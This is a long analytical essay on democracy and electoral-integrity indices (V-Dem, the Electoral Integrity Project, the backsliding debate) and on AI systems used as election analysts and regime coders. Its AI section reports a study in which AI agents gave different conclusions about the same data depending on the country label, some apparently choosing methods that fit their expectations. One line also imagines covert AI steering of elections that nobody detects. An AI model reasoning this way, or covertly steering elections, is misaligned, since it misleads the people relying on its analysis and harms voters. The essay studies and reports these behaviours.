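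India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, dismissed international democracy rankings in March 2021, and the government set up committees to monitor them, according to The Wire. Internal documents from that year, described by openDemocracy, show that the law ministry wanted to know how the EIU calculated its index and whether it considered information from governments, so Indian diplomats in London asked one of its economists. Low ratings also cause disputes in established democracies, as happened when the Electoral Integrity Project rated North Carolina.

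The most detailed official criticism came from Sanyal and Arora, a member and the deputy director of the prime minister's Economic Advisory Council. Their 2022 paper, *Why India Does Poorly on Global Perception Indices*, examined V-Dem, Freedom House and the EIU. According to a summary in Swarajya, an Indian magazine, they objected that the scores depend on the opinions of three to six unknown experts and that the questions are too subjective. They also complained that V-Dem and Freedom House put India at the same level as during the Emergency of the 1970s, when Indira Gandhi's government jailed its opponents and censored the press. In a newspaper article, they added that V-Dem ranked Lesotho, which had a coup in 2014, far above India.

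Lindberg replied in an interview with Sharma (2023) that the allegations were untrue and India's rating was fair. Business Standard's *No method in the madness* criticised the reply for dismissing reasoned objections because they came from people close to the government. By its account, Lindberg also hinted that the comparison with Lesotho was racist. Even if the comparison were racist, that would not answer the objections to V-Dem's method.

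The comparison with Lesotho is weak, because a coup in 2014 doesn't show how democratic the country was eight years later. The complaint about small, anonymous panels is partly fair. V-Dem publishes the experts' individual answers, but because the experts are anonymous, outsiders can't check whether they share a political outlook.

The comparison with the Emergency is the most serious objection. Two periods can get the same score for different reasons, so equal scores don't mean that V-Dem considers modern India identical to India in 1976. But V-Dem has recruited new experts to rate the years since 2005, and many of them may not have rated the 1970s. A comparison over 50 years therefore depends on how well the measurement model puts ratings from earlier and newer experts on the same scale.

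Random disagreement among the experts is unlikely to explain India's label, because V-Dem's table places the country outside the grey zone. If the label is wrong, the likely causes are the formula, the threshold or an error that most of the experts share.

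## The Electoral Integrity Project's expert survey

The Electoral Integrity Project, which the political scientist Pippa Norris founded in 2012, asks experts about one election at a time, whereas V-Dem's experts rate a country year by year. The project sends out its survey, Perceptions of Electoral Integrity (PEI), about a month after the polls close. Norris (2017) argues in *Constructing expert indices measuring electoral integrity* that judgements have settled by then and memories are still fresh. She doubts that anyone can accurately rate elections going back to 1900, as V-Dem asks its experts to do.

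The project invites around 40 experts per election, mostly political scientists who have published on the country's elections or can otherwise show their knowledge. They rate statements such as "Votes were counted fairly" on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The survey takes about 12 minutes, according to *Perceptions of Electoral Integrity*, a project page for participants.

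The survey originally had 49 core statements, but the main index now uses 47 (Garnett, James and Caal-Lam, *Electoral Integrity Global Report 2025*). The project dropped the statements on postal and internet voting because countries can make voting convenient in other ways. A longer index with 62 statements starts in 2023.

Both indices add up the answers and put the total on a scale from 0 to 100. If each answer counts from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), the 47-statement index is

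index = 100 × (sum of answers − 47) / 188

An expert who always chooses the middle answer gives the election a score of 50. All statements have equal weight, so changing one answer from best to worst lowers the expert's score by about 2.1 points.

The project now ranks countries by a third index, for which it groups the statements under four principles (contestation, participation, deliberation and adjudication), calculates a score for each, and averages the four. The choice of index can change an election's score a lot. Venezuela's 2024 election scores 19 on the 47-statement index and 32 on the third index.

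### Eleven stages of an election

The statements cover 11 stages. For each stage, the table gives one statement and the average score for elections held in 2024, based on the original statements. Agreeing with a negative statement lowers the score.

| Stage | Example | Average, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Electoral laws | Electoral laws were unfair to smaller parties | 57 |
| Electoral procedures | Elections were well managed | 66 |
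| District boundaries | Boundaries favored incumbents | 60 |
| Voter registration | The electoral register was inaccurate | 58 |
| Party and candidate registration | Some opposition candidates were prevented from running | 57 |
| Campaign media | TV news favored the governing party | 48 |
| Campaign finance | Rich people bought elections | 43 |
| Voting process | Some fraudulent votes were cast | 65 |
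| Vote count | Votes were counted fairly | 69 |
| Results | Parties/candidates challenged the results | 66 |
| Electoral authorities | The election authorities were impartial | 59 |

Campaign finance and media are the weakest stages worldwide, as in earlier years, and the vote count is the strongest. These average scores depend on what the project asks. Including the newer statements lowers the score for the voting process from 65 to 52, partly because experts now also consider whether some groups vote much less than others.

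The stage scores are most useful for elections where the counting was much better than the campaign:

| Election | Boundaries | Media | Finance | Vote count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary 2022 | 8 | 21 | 23 | 77 |
| Turkey 2023 | 51 | 20 | 9 | 60 |
| United States 2024 | 17 | 44 | 40 | 80 |
| Russia 2021 | 8 | 32 | 13 | 22 |

The experts on Hungary judged that officials counted the votes fairly well after a campaign that strongly favoured the government. If they are right, an election fingerprint could look completely ordinary. In Turkey, Klimek's team found no significant sign of ballot stuffing in 2023, but the experts gave the media 20 and campaign finance 9. Russia was the only one of these countries where the experts rated the count as badly as the campaign, which fits the evidence of millions of anomalous votes there.

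### The newest data

The latest release, PEI 11.0, came out in July 2025. It covers 643 elections in 170 countries up to December 2024, including 57 from that year. Scores for an election held in January 2024 therefore appeared about a year and a half after the vote.

Iceland, Lithuania, Finland and Uruguay held the highest-scoring elections of 2024, and Syria, Rwanda, Chad, Iran and Belarus held the lowest-scoring. Based on each country's most recent election, Sweden ranks first with 89 and Egypt last with 11. Scores rose in 21 countries in 2024 and fell in 33, according to the report's highlights, but a later passage gives 20 and 24. Garnett and colleagues found no statistically significant worldwide trend since 2012.

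Venezuela was one of the five countries with the most notable improvements, although its score remained among the world's lowest. Maduro lost the election being rated, according to the tally sheets. The main opposition had boycotted the previous national election, so experts may have rewarded a more competitive campaign. They scored the stages closest to the fraud at 25 for the count and 11 for the results.

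The survey's response rate was 29% for elections up to mid-2016. It fell to 13% in 2023, according to the Quality of Government Institute (QoG) in Gothenburg, and to 10% in 2024. If 40 experts are invited, that is a drop from about 12 responses to four. If individual ratings of an election have a standard deviation of 15 points, the 95% margin of error for their average rises from about ±8 points with 12 responses to about ±15 with four.

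For 54 of the 170 countries, the score for the most recent election rests on only two or three experts. Two people rated Lithuania's election, which ranks near the top of the 2024 list. The margin of error is also valid only if the experts who answer resemble those who don't, which is hard to check when nine in ten don't answer.

### North Carolina and North Korea

After the November 2016 US election, the project surveyed 726 political scientists about the states where they worked. *Electoral Integrity in all 50 states, ranked by experts* (Norris, Garnett and Grömping, 2016) ranked Vermont among the best states and Arizona last, and gave North Carolina a score of 58.

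Andrew Reynolds, a University of North Carolina political scientist who had helped design the method, wrote about this score in a local newspaper. In the article, which NC SPIN reproduced as *North Carolina is no longer classified as a democracy*, he says the state is no longer considered "a fully functioning democracy". According to Carolina Journal, he also compared the state's overall score with those of Cuba, Indonesia and Sierra Leone. North Carolina got 7 out of 100 on district boundaries, which Reynolds called the worst score the project had ever recorded.

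The article spread widely. Reynolds also pointed out that the state legislature had just taken powers away from the incoming governor. This may be a good reason to worry about democracy in North Carolina, but the survey has no question about governors' powers, so the score of 58 doesn't support that argument.

Gelman (2017), a statistician and political scientist at Columbia University, called the story bogus. Twelve states had scored lower than North Carolina, so by Reynolds's logic they weren't democracies either. Gelman also looked up the project's report on 2014, which gave Cuba 65.6 and North Korea 65.3. North Korea got more than 50 at every stage, including 74 for the vote count, 78 for media coverage and 84 for campaign finance. Two or three people had responded for North Korea, a response rate of 6%.

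Nick Stevenson, the reader who had alerted Gelman, also noticed a discrepancy that complicates the comparison. The 2014 report gave the 2012 US presidential election a score of 70.2, but Norris later told him that the score was 63 and that nobody had recalibrated the scores. If all the older scores were too high by the same amount, North Korea's would have been about 58, the same as North Carolina's.

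### What the project conceded and changed

Norris's first reply mostly described the method. In a second reply, Norris (2017) conceded that the survey measures electoral integrity, which is "far from equivalent" to democracy. This removes the basis for the headline about North Carolina. Norris added that the project's research publications had never ranked states against countries, and that scholars had yet to settle whether anyone should.

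Norris also accepted that the North Korean data were unreliable. The project had already dropped North Korea, along with Trinidad and Tobago, in 2015. A footnote in the first reply gave too few responses as the reason, but Norris elsewhere cited problems with the experts and doubts about their answers. A commenter pointed out that Mauritania and Slovenia also had only two respondents but stayed in the data.

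If the project removed North Korea because the result was absurd, similar errors could remain for countries whose politics are less familiar. Gelman's main objection was that the same method had produced all the other scores, and Norris did not really answer it.

In 2017 Norris still defended rating one-party states, arguing that the ratings provided a benchmark for later change. The project now excludes North Korea and Cuba because only the ruling party's candidates can stand there. It has also added questions and introduced the index based on four principles. It continued to survey the American states, as in *Electoral Integrity in the 2020 U.S. Elections*.

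Some results are still hard to believe. In the 2025 report, Qatar, which bans political parties, scores 64, based on ratings from four experts. The United Kingdom also scores 64, and the United States scores 54.

The formula is part of the problem. Under the original index, if an expert said that officials had barred opposition candidates and that voters had no genuine choice, but gave the best answer to the other 47 statements, the election would still score about 96 out of 100. Norris rejected giving some statements more weight, arguing that governments restrict competition in different ways and that any single "break in the chain" undermines an election. That is a good argument against adding up the answers. The newer PEI index still takes averages, while V-Dem's electoral index is calculated partly by multiplying its components.

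The formula doesn't account for North Korea's media score of 78, though. Those experts either misjudged the country badly or read the statements in a way the project hadn't intended.

### Agreement with other evidence

Norris's main defence was that PEI scores have a correlation of 0.82 with V-Dem's, which means the two share about two-thirds of their variation. Most of this agreement probably comes from the large differences between countries like Denmark and Syria, so it is weak evidence that PEI ranks fairly similar countries correctly. Norris named Ethiopia, Cuba, Guyana and Poland as outliers, and acknowledged that both sources could be wrong.

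V-Dem's data offer reasonable support for the project's claim that American elections compare badly with those of similar countries. Among 28 Western democracies, the United States had the lowest average rating for free and fair elections between 2000 and 2012. V-Dem doesn't rate individual states, however.

The Pew Center's index of American states covers things like waiting times and turnout. *Comparing Two Measures of Electoral Integrity in the American States* (2021) found a surprisingly low correlation between Pew's 2014 index and the project's 2016 survey. The two measure different things in different years, so this doesn't prove the survey wrong, but the state scores lack the outside support that the country scores have.

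There is little evidence on how closely the survey's results match election observers' reports. The Electoral Integrity Project (2013) reported that its pilot survey had identified many of the same problems as observers. But International IDEA's *What We Know About Disputed Elections* says there are no comprehensive studies linking observers' reports to expert assessments.

Castanho Silva and Littvay (2019), in *Comparative Research is Harder Than We Thought*, tested whether experts on different regions use the questions in the same way. Their approach treats each answer as

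answer = a + b × true quality + error

A comparison of regional averages is fair only if a and b are the same in every region. If a is lower in one region, experts on that region give lower answers for equally good elections. Castanho Silva and Littvay found that this condition failed for all 11 stages, whether they divided the world into five continents or nine regions. For example, experts on Africa gave answers 0.42 standard deviations below those of other experts for equally good elections when judging whether people had cast fraudulent votes.

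The differences remained after they adjusted the answers using anchoring vignettes, and surveying more experts wouldn't remove them. Voter registration was the most comparable stage, and Western Europe was the most problematic region. Comparing Hungary's media score with its vote-count score carries less of this risk than comparing Hungary with Ghana, but experts may also be stricter about some stages than others.

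### Experts' politics and losers' complaints

Norris tested whether the experts' personal characteristics predicted their ratings. Age, sex and education didn't, but experts based in the country gave higher ratings than foreigners, and those who knew the election better also gave higher ratings. V-Dem found the opposite. Neither result shows which group is closer to the truth.

The 2016 state survey is a harder test because the experts were American academics judging a very partisan contest. States with Democratic legislatures scored higher than those with Republican legislatures on 10 of the 11 stages. The gap was significant for district boundaries, registration, electoral laws and the performance of officials. Some of the gap may be real, since several Republican legislatures had passed voting restrictions that courts later struck down, but some may come from academics' dislike of Republicans.

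Norris and colleagues acknowledged that people might not consider political scientists neutral, and replied that the questions mention no party. This is a weak defence, because an expert asked whether boundaries favoured incumbents knows which party drew them. A more convincing test would compare how liberal and conservative experts rated the same state, and the project did ask experts about their ideology. But states with only a handful of responses might have no conservative expert to compare.

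Complaints from the losing side lower the score by design. Three of the four original statements on the results stage are about whether parties challenged the outcome and whether it led to peaceful or violent protests. Together they can lower the 47-statement index by about six points, even if the complaints are baseless. According to Norris and colleagues, this was the only stage on which Democratic states did not do better than Republican states in 2016, probably because of protests in several large cities against Trump's victory.

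After Brazil's 2022 election, supporters of the defeated president, Jair Bolsonaro, blocked roads and refused to accept the result. Experts gave the election 93 for the vote count and 35 for the results stage. In Turkmenistan, where hardly anyone would dare to protest, the 2023 parliamentary election got 20 for the count and 79 for the results stage.

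## Whether expert scores follow events or mood

V-Dem reports that democracy has declined worldwide over the past ten or fifteen years. Part of that reported decline may be due to stricter scoring, because V-Dem's model can't detect whether experts everywhere have become stricter at the same time.

In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng (2024) checked whether the decline in expert scores also appears in facts that require little judgement, such as whether the ruling party lost an election. They call an indicator objective if several qualified people with the same information would give the same answer.

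### Incumbents keep losing

Little and Meng used existing datasets on elections and political institutions, mostly from 1980 to 2020, and figures on journalists from the Committee to Protect Journalists, a New York non-profit.

| Indicator | Worldwide trend |
|---|---|
| Ruling party loses the election | Rose from 1980 to 2000, no clear trend since |
| Winner's share of votes (presidential) or seats (legislative) | Generally falling |
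| Multiparty competition, from 0 to 1 | Rose from about 0.7 to 0.95 in the 1990s, stable since |
| Constitutional rules on term limits, succession and dismissal | Rose after the Cold War, flat or slightly rising since |
| Leaders trying to evade term limits, 2000–2018 | No clear trend |
| Journalists jailed | Rising since about 2000 |
| Journalists murdered | Falling since about 2008 |

The term-limit data cover 234 cases in which a leader reached the end of a term and could not legally run again. Leaders made a serious attempt to stay in 60 of these cases and succeeded in 34. All 60 attempts took place in authoritarian or hybrid regimes.

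Little and Meng averaged 12 of their indicators into an index that was near its record high in 2020, while the average scores from V-Dem and Freedom House had fallen modestly. Their index does fall from about 2018 if they weight countries by population, but that decline depends heavily on India and China.

They offer two explanations for the gap. Rulers may have switched to subtler methods that only experts can detect, or the experts may have changed. In their model of the second possibility,

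change in average score = real change in democracy + change in the experts' shared bias

The bias could grow because experts read more about democratic decline, because their standards rise, or because they expect their own country to fit the global story. Little and Meng think growing bias probably explains some of the gap. In *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* (2024), their response to critics, they agree that some countries are backsliding. But they claim that nobody has yet produced good enough evidence of a worldwide decline.

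### V-Dem's reply

Knutsen, Marquardt and eight colleagues, including Staffan Lindberg of V-Dem, published one reply, *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (2024). They mainly object that most of Little and Meng's indicators don't cover the courts, the press and civil society, which elected leaders now tend to weaken as they gradually concentrate power.

Full marks are also too easy to get on several indicators. On one scale of legislative competition, a country gets the top score if its largest party has less than 75% of the seats, so that party could grow from 51% to 74% without affecting the score. Formal rules such as term limits can be misleading as well. Rafael Correa abolished them in Ecuador to seek another term, but Erdoğan adopted them in Turkey while centralising power.

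Some of the resulting country scores are absurd. China got a perfect 1.00 every year from 1982 to 2017, including the year of the Tiananmen Square massacre. Only four of the 12 indicators had data for China, and full marks are easy to get on all four. Turkey's best score, 0.95, was for 1980, when the army seized power.

Little and Meng had warned against using the index for individual countries, and a constant error in a country's score doesn't distort its trend. But a country with undeserved full marks may keep them when conditions get worse, which would hide the decline. The best answer to this criticism is that the winners' shares of votes and seats, which have no such ceiling, didn't rise either.

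Missing data are another problem. Knutsen and colleagues found that 43% of the yearly country scores lacked at least a quarter of the indicators, and that gaps were more common where democracy was declining, which would hide some of the decline. However, they used V-Dem's index to identify where democracy was declining, so the argument will mainly convince people who already trust that index.

They also question how objective the objective data are. In the dataset that supplies many of the election indicators, two coders working on the same case agreed 83% of the time on average, but only 58% of the time on one question.

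### Tests for growing pessimism

Knutsen and colleagues found a statistically clear fall in V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index in 32 countries between 2012 and 2022, a clear rise in 11, and no clear change in more than 100. If the same pessimism had affected all experts equally, scores should have fallen in most countries. Scores fell most often on questions about censorship, free expression and civil society, and least often on questions about elections.

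This is decent evidence against a uniform bias, though a small uniform bias could still produce uneven changes in the scores. In the earlier example of Ana and Ben, each answer covered one point on the underlying scale. If all experts became stricter by 0.2 points, only about one in five would change their answer.

The figure of 32 countries also weakens the evidence from election losses. Suppose ruling parties normally lose one election in three, and their chance of losing halved in 32 of the world's roughly 180 countries. The worldwide rate of losses would fall from 33% to about 30%. With 600 elections in each decade, the margin of error when comparing two decades is about five points, so a three-point fall could easily be chance. The objective data are good evidence against a dramatic worldwide collapse, but V-Dem's unweighted average doesn't show one either.

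Knutsen and colleagues also compared the 2019 and 2023 releases for 23 questions to check whether experts had lowered their past ratings, which V-Dem allows them to do at each update. Fewer than 1.4% of experts had changed their scores on any question, and the changes were not consistently pessimistic. This test is weaker than it looks, because changing standards distort the trend most when experts leave their old ratings alone. If an expert gave 2012 a 3 and now gives identical conditions a 2, the data show a decline that never happened, unless the expert also lowers the 2012 rating to 2.

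The timing of the decline offers some support for V-Dem. Little and Meng show that academic papers and *New York Times* articles on democratic backsliding have multiplied, but Knutsen and colleagues point out that ten-year declines in V-Dem's scores became more common from about 2000, years before the boom in academic papers. Little and Meng themselves cite a 2015 essay in which Levitsky and Way noted that many scholars had worried about a decline before any appeared in the data. If expert scores simply followed the mood, they should have fallen then. However, a V-Dem score for 2008 can include ratings that an expert entered in 2020, so the year of a score doesn't show the expert's mood when entering the rating.

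Weidmann (2024), in *Recent Events and the Coding of Cross-National Indicators*, avoided this problem by using the dates on which experts entered their ratings. Dramatic events in a country shortly before experts rated it had a small effect on how they rated its past, mainly on questions directly related to the events. This is reassuring about sudden shocks, but the test could miss a slow worldwide change in attitudes.

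### An experiment on the experts

*Global Trends and Expert Perceptions* (Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues, 2025) describes the most direct test, a survey that V-Dem added to its 2024 questionnaire. About 20% of the experts (334 people) took part, and 88% of them thought democracy had declined worldwide over the past decade.

The researchers randomly chose about half the participants to answer a question about global democracy before questions about their own country. If global pessimism affects local judgements, this reminder should make the local answers more negative. The survey also asked about restaurant quality, which should be unrelated to democracy. The answers run from 0 (substantial decline) to 1 (substantial improvement).

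| Trend in the expert's own country | Without the reminder | With the reminder | Difference (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 0.35 | 0.31 | −0.04 (−0.11 to 0.02) |
| Restaurant quality | 0.71 | 0.63 | −0.08 (−0.14 to −0.02) |

Only the effect on restaurants is statistically significant. Marquardt and colleagues conclude that experts can keep global trends out of their judgements about democracy, where they have expertise. They may be right, but the range for democracy includes −0.08, the effect on restaurants, so the data don't show that the experts treated the two differently. More importantly, everyone in the survey had already lived through the same decade of alarming news, and an experiment that adds one more reminder can't measure that decade's effect.

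Marquardt and colleagues also compared the survey answers with the ratings the same people had given for V-Dem. Among experts on the same country, those who were more pessimistic about the world recorded somewhat larger declines in that country. The researchers call the relationship small, but the average decline these experts recorded between 2012 and 2023 was also small, at about 3% of the scale for the questions in V-Dem's liberal democracy index. According to their regression, the ratings would have been higher by about the same amount if the experts had been neutral about global trends instead of pessimistic.

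This doesn't prove that pessimism created the decline. An expert who sees democracy failing at home may then assume that it is failing elsewhere. Even if the whole relationship were bias, it could explain a slight fall in the world average but not the collapse of Turkey's score under Erdoğan. The large declines in particular countries are therefore much better established than the small decline in the world average.

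### Why subtle rulers and stricter experts look alike

A government can pressure advertisers to abandon critical newspapers and fill the courts with loyal judges while still holding elections on time, allowing several parties to run, and respecting term limits. Experts who follow the country would then lower their scores while the objective indicators stayed the same. The same pattern would appear if the government did nothing new but the experts became less tolerant of what it was already doing.

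| What changes | Objective indicators | Expert scores |
|---|---|---|
| More open manipulation, such as banning parties | Worse | Worse |
| More subtle manipulation, which experts notice | Little change | Worse |
| Stricter or gloomier experts | No change | Worse |
| More manipulation that nobody notices | Little or no change | No change |

Little and Meng reply that subtle manipulation should still help rulers win, so incumbents should be losing less often. They accept that rulers have changed their methods. By one count they cite, takeovers by elected executives made up about half of all democratic breakdowns in the 1970s and, more recently, about 90%. But they argue that a change of method doesn't mean there is more backsliding overall.

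Their reply is reasonable, but it assumes that rulers are about as popular as before. Suppose voters would once have removed 30 governments in 100 elections. If voters are now angrier and want to remove 45, but manipulation saves 15 of those, 30 governments still lose. Little and Meng mention this possibility and say they know of no evidence for it, but nobody seems to have ruled it out.

### Evidence that could separate the two

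V-Dem already has data that could test whether its experts' standards have changed. Because new experts also rate past years, someone who joined in 2022 judged 2012 and 2021 at about the same time, presumably by the same standard. If new experts record as large a decline between those years as long-serving experts do, changing standards can't be the main cause. If they record a much smaller one, the long-serving experts have probably become stricter. Outsiders could also make this comparison with the published individual ratings.

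The test is imperfect because new experts know what happened later. *Hindsight bias in expert surveys* found that V-Dem's experts disagreed more about the years before a democratic crisis, which may mean that knowing about the crisis affected some of their ratings. The new experts may also have absorbed the idea of a global decline in democracy and applied it to earlier years.

According to Coppedge and colleagues, V-Dem adjusts for differences between new and long-serving experts when it calculates a country's starting value. If new experts average 2.4 for the years that both groups rated and long-serving experts average 2.7, V-Dem adds 0.3 to the new experts' scores. Since 2020, it has instead asked new experts to rate selected earlier dates, which gives them a longer frame of reference. Neither measure corrects for a long-serving expert who rated 2010 by one standard and 2020 by a harsher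 one. Knutsen and colleagues concede that if all of a country's experts became stricter together, the measurement model probably could not adjust. Coppedge and colleagues also refer readers to an analysis of time-varying error by Tetteh and Edgell (2024), but the only work under those names in their bibliography is *Education, Indoctrination, and Mass Mobilization in Autocracies*.

V-Dem could check whether experts' standards have changed by giving them the same anchoring vignette, a description of an imaginary case, several years apart. Lower ratings the second time would show that their standards had become stricter. The test wouldn't detect experts whose standards stayed the same but who got an overly negative impression of real events from the news.

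Another approach links expert scores to observable facts. *Measuring Backsliding with Observables* (Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method for this, and *Measuring electoral democracy with observables* (2026) presents an index that uses random forests and covers more countries than any existing one. An analyst could learn from older data which facts usually go with which scores, then check whether recent scores are lower than the facts predict. If they are, the experts might have become stricter, or rulers might have moved to methods that the facts don't cover. The gap would help the analyst choose which countries to examine, but it wouldn't show which explanation is right. Language models can't settle this either. *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes* (Weidmann, Faulborn and García, 2025) found that one model consistently rated countries higher than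 the experts did and another mostly rated them lower.

The best evidence would be detailed facts about the supposed subtle manipulation. Little and Meng suggest asking experts for facts such as the percentage of the media that the state owns. Court records, leaked documents and records of individual events could provide similar evidence of other methods of manipulation. If experts lowered a country's media score in 2018, and documents later revealed that the government had started paying off editors that year, the experts were following events. If such evidence rarely turned up where scores had fallen, mood would become the more likely explanation.

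### Manipulation that nobody notices

Both sides assume that somebody can see the manipulation. Little and Meng look for it in election results, and V-Dem relies on experts who know what is happening in the country. If the manipulation were invisible, the objective indicators would show normal elections with several parties, legal candidates and plausible winners. A ruling party that always won would eventually attract attention, but this could take decades, because long winning streaks also happen by chance. If ruling parties lose one fair election in three, about 13% of them will win five in a row. Someone who secretly helped different parties at different times wouldn't produce even a suspicious winning streak.

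Covert AI steering would give the experts nothing to react to, so their ratings would not change. A gloomy expert might lower the score anyway, but would be just as likely to lower the score of a neighboring country with honest elections.

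## AI systems as election analysts and regime coders

Researchers are beginning to use AI both to analyse election returns and to rate regimes. Koenig chose the forensic indicators that his classifier combined. An AI agent, a language model that can open files and write and run code, chooses the analysis itself. This lets it examine far more data than a person could, but it also means that the agent's expectations about a country could affect what it finds there.

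### The same returns under three country names

In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, Yang (2026) tested this with invented election returns. Each dataset covered about 12,000 to 16,000 precincts and included results from four elections, votes in another race on the same ballot, and data on how and when officials counted each batch. The agents read that candidate A had won and that the loser's supporters alleged fraud in some centrally counted results. They had to estimate how many percentage points manipulation had added to A's lead and say whether the figure was more than 0.5. They could not answer "cannot determine."

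The true figure was about 0.9 points, so the right answer was yes, although the manipulation hadn't changed the winner. An agent could, for example, compare the race with earlier elections or with the other race on the ballot. Some defensible methods recovered the true figure, while others gave a result below 0.5 or one compatible with no fraud.

Yang gave four agents the same numbers, described as coming from the 2024 election in the United States, an unnamed country X or Venezuela. Yang made ten versions of the dataset and ran each agent five times on each version under each description, for a total of 600 runs. In a separate exercise, Yang had repeatedly asked the agents which of two elections was more likely to have involved fraud. All four ranked Venezuela as most likely, country X second and the United States last.

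The agents' conclusions followed the same order. They found the most manipulation in returns labeled "Venezuela" and the least in returns labeled "United States". GPT-5.6 Sol showed this pattern too, but Yang describes the effect as limited. Every dataset contained real manipulation, so the agents were more likely to miss it under the "United States" label than under the "Venezuela" label.

Every dataset in the election task was manipulated, so the task can't show whether the agents would also raise false alarms about Venezuela. A medical task in the same study suggests that they might. The agents analysed 20,000 invented patient records to decide whether an exposure (alcohol, an unnamed "X" or COVID-19 vaccination) caused throat cancer. The exposure was harmful in only one of the task's two designs.

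| Agent | Election task | Harmful exposure: how much more often the agent said yes for alcohol than for the vaccine | Harmless exposure: wrong yes for vaccine / alcohol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | More fraud found in "Venezuela" | 84 points | 0% / 24% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | More fraud found in "Venezuela" | 70 points | 2% / 46% |
| GLM-5.2 | More fraud found in "Venezuela" | 88 points | 18% / 74% |
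| GPT-5.6 Sol | Same direction, limited effect | No effect | 26% / 32% |

Using background knowledge about a country can be reasonable. Suppose a set of returns is twice as likely to occur with serious manipulation as without it. An analyst who thought manipulation 80% likely beforehand should now think it 89% likely, and one who started at 10% should move to 18%. But people who commission an analysis usually want to know how much the returns should change their own estimate. If a reader also starts at 80% and treats the analyst's 89% as independent evidence, the reader counts the same suspicion twice and ends up at about 97%.

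It would be worse if agents chose their methods to get the answer they expected. Yang's evidence for this comes mainly from the medical task. When the exposure was harmful, adjusting for doctor's visits and medication recorded after the exposure hid some of the harm. GLM-5.2 preferred this faulty adjustment in 72% of vaccine runs and 40% of alcohol runs. When the exposure was harmless, the same adjustment made it look harmful, and GLM-5.2 preferred it in none of the vaccine runs and 20% of the alcohol runs. A fixed belief about how vaccines or alcohol work wouldn't explain this difference. Yang calls the evidence suggestive, and the pattern was weaker in the election task.

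Clearer instructions narrowed the gap between alcohol and the vaccine from 88 points to 54 when Yang told GLM-5.2 which effect to estimate and which measurements came after the exposure. GPT-5.6 Sol did better without such help, and its logs show that it often applied one fixed rule regardless of intermediate results. An election analyst could also remove the country's name, but an agent might still recognise real returns.

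The experiment used synthetic data and gave each agent a single session in which nobody questioned its choices. Still, it shows an advantage of AI analysts, because Yang could inspect every command the agents ran and repeat the same analysis hundreds of times, which is hardly possible with human experts.

### Language models as democracy coders

The study by Weidmann and colleagues gave two language models, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 70B, the exact wording of 53 V-Dem questions and asked them to rate 171 countries for 2023. The models had no documents to read, so they answered from what they had learned in training. The researchers used V-Dem scores published after that training ended, so the models could not have copied them.

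Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026), in *JEV versus LLMs*, repeated the task with three newer models. One of them, JEV, returns a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. The table gives their results for all five models. The correlation measures how closely a model's ratings follow V-Dem's across the questions for each country, averaged over countries. A negative difference means the model rated countries as less democratic than the experts did. Most questions use a scale from 0 to 4.

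| Model | Correlation | Average difference | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.63 | −0.28 | 49% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 0.50 | +0.50 | 46% |
| JEV | 0.68 | −0.16 | 54% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.63 | −0.09 | 52% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.59 | −0.17 | 51% |

These results are decent for models working from a country's name alone, but copying V-Dem's scores from the year before would have been easier and much more accurate. Only 877 of the 9,041 scores changed between 2022 and 2023, so the copy would have matched about 90% of them. It would have missed every change, though, and changes are what people most want to know about. The models matched only 29–38% of the scores that had changed.

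Of the two original models, GPT-4o gave lower ratings than the experts in about 80% of countries, and Llama gave higher ratings in 97%. The gaps were largest where V-Dem's experts disagreed with each other, which is where a second opinion would be most useful. In a close look at El Salvador and Niger, Weidmann and colleagues found that the models were no more accurate on easily observed matters, such as whether parties are banned, than on vaguer ones. The errors therefore look more like a general leaning than a lack of information.

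When Weidmann and colleagues averaged the two models, their opposite leanings mostly cancelled out, and the gap shrank to about 0.1. They warned that this works only if researchers know each model's leaning in advance. The three newer models, for example, all give lower scores than the experts, so their average is about 0.14 below the experts', a larger gap than GPT-6 Luna's alone. These gaps are small, and the experts could be the ones who are wrong, but adding more models with the same leaning would not close the gaps.

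The models' confidence does not always indicate when they are likely to be wrong. GPT-6 Luna gave its chosen answers an average probability of 91% but matched V-Dem only 52% of the time. JEV's probabilities were much closer to its success rate.

Neither study included the questions that V-Dem asks only in election years, such as whether the election was free and fair. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well a model would judge a particular election.

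Models cost far less than human experts. Weidmann and colleagues spent less than €150 on 9,063 ratings that they think would have cost tens of thousands of euros from human experts. At the prices Denney and DiGiuseppe report, the whole set would now cost about 11 to 53 US cents. A model can also rate every country every month, including small countries for which V-Dem struggles to find five experts. Because the same model rates every country, researchers depend less on the few experts who know two countries well, though the model may still be harsher on some countries than others.

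Models can also give reasons for each score. Songhori (2026), in *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models*, had four models rate the power of the state and of society in 12 countries, decade by decade. The models first listed the main events of each decade, then gave a score and a one-sentence justification. Songhori had expected Zambia to be rated a weak state, but the models rated its state and society as fairly strong and balanced, based on the country's multiparty politics and peaceful transfers of power since 1991. A reader who disagrees can check those events and argue about their importance. Readers can't check V-Dem's scores this way because its experts don't record the facts behind them.

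### Five experts who consult the same model

V-Dem's model can't correct an error that all the experts share, and an AI model that they all consult could cause one. Suppose an election should score 1.5 on V-Dem's scale for free and fair elections because of fraud that is hard to see. Five experts study it separately, and each is somewhat wrong. Five others ask the same AI model for background. The AI model has no information about the fraud, and its reassuring answer raises all their ratings by about a point and makes them more alike.

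| Expert | Working separately | Using the same model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Average | 1.5 | 2.5 |

The first group's errors almost cancel out. The second group's result is one point too high, enough to cross the threshold of 2 that V-Dem requires for a democracy. Its ratings differ by at most 0.5, compared with 1.1 in the first group, so V-Dem's measurement model would assign more certainty to the second group's result even though it is less accurate.

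Experts who use different models would be better off only if those models made different mistakes. If n raters have errors of the same typical size, and r is the correlation between any two raters' errors, their average is as accurate as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent raters. With a correlation of 0.2, five raters are worth 2.8 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.77, they are worth 1.2, and 20 raters would be worth only 1.3.

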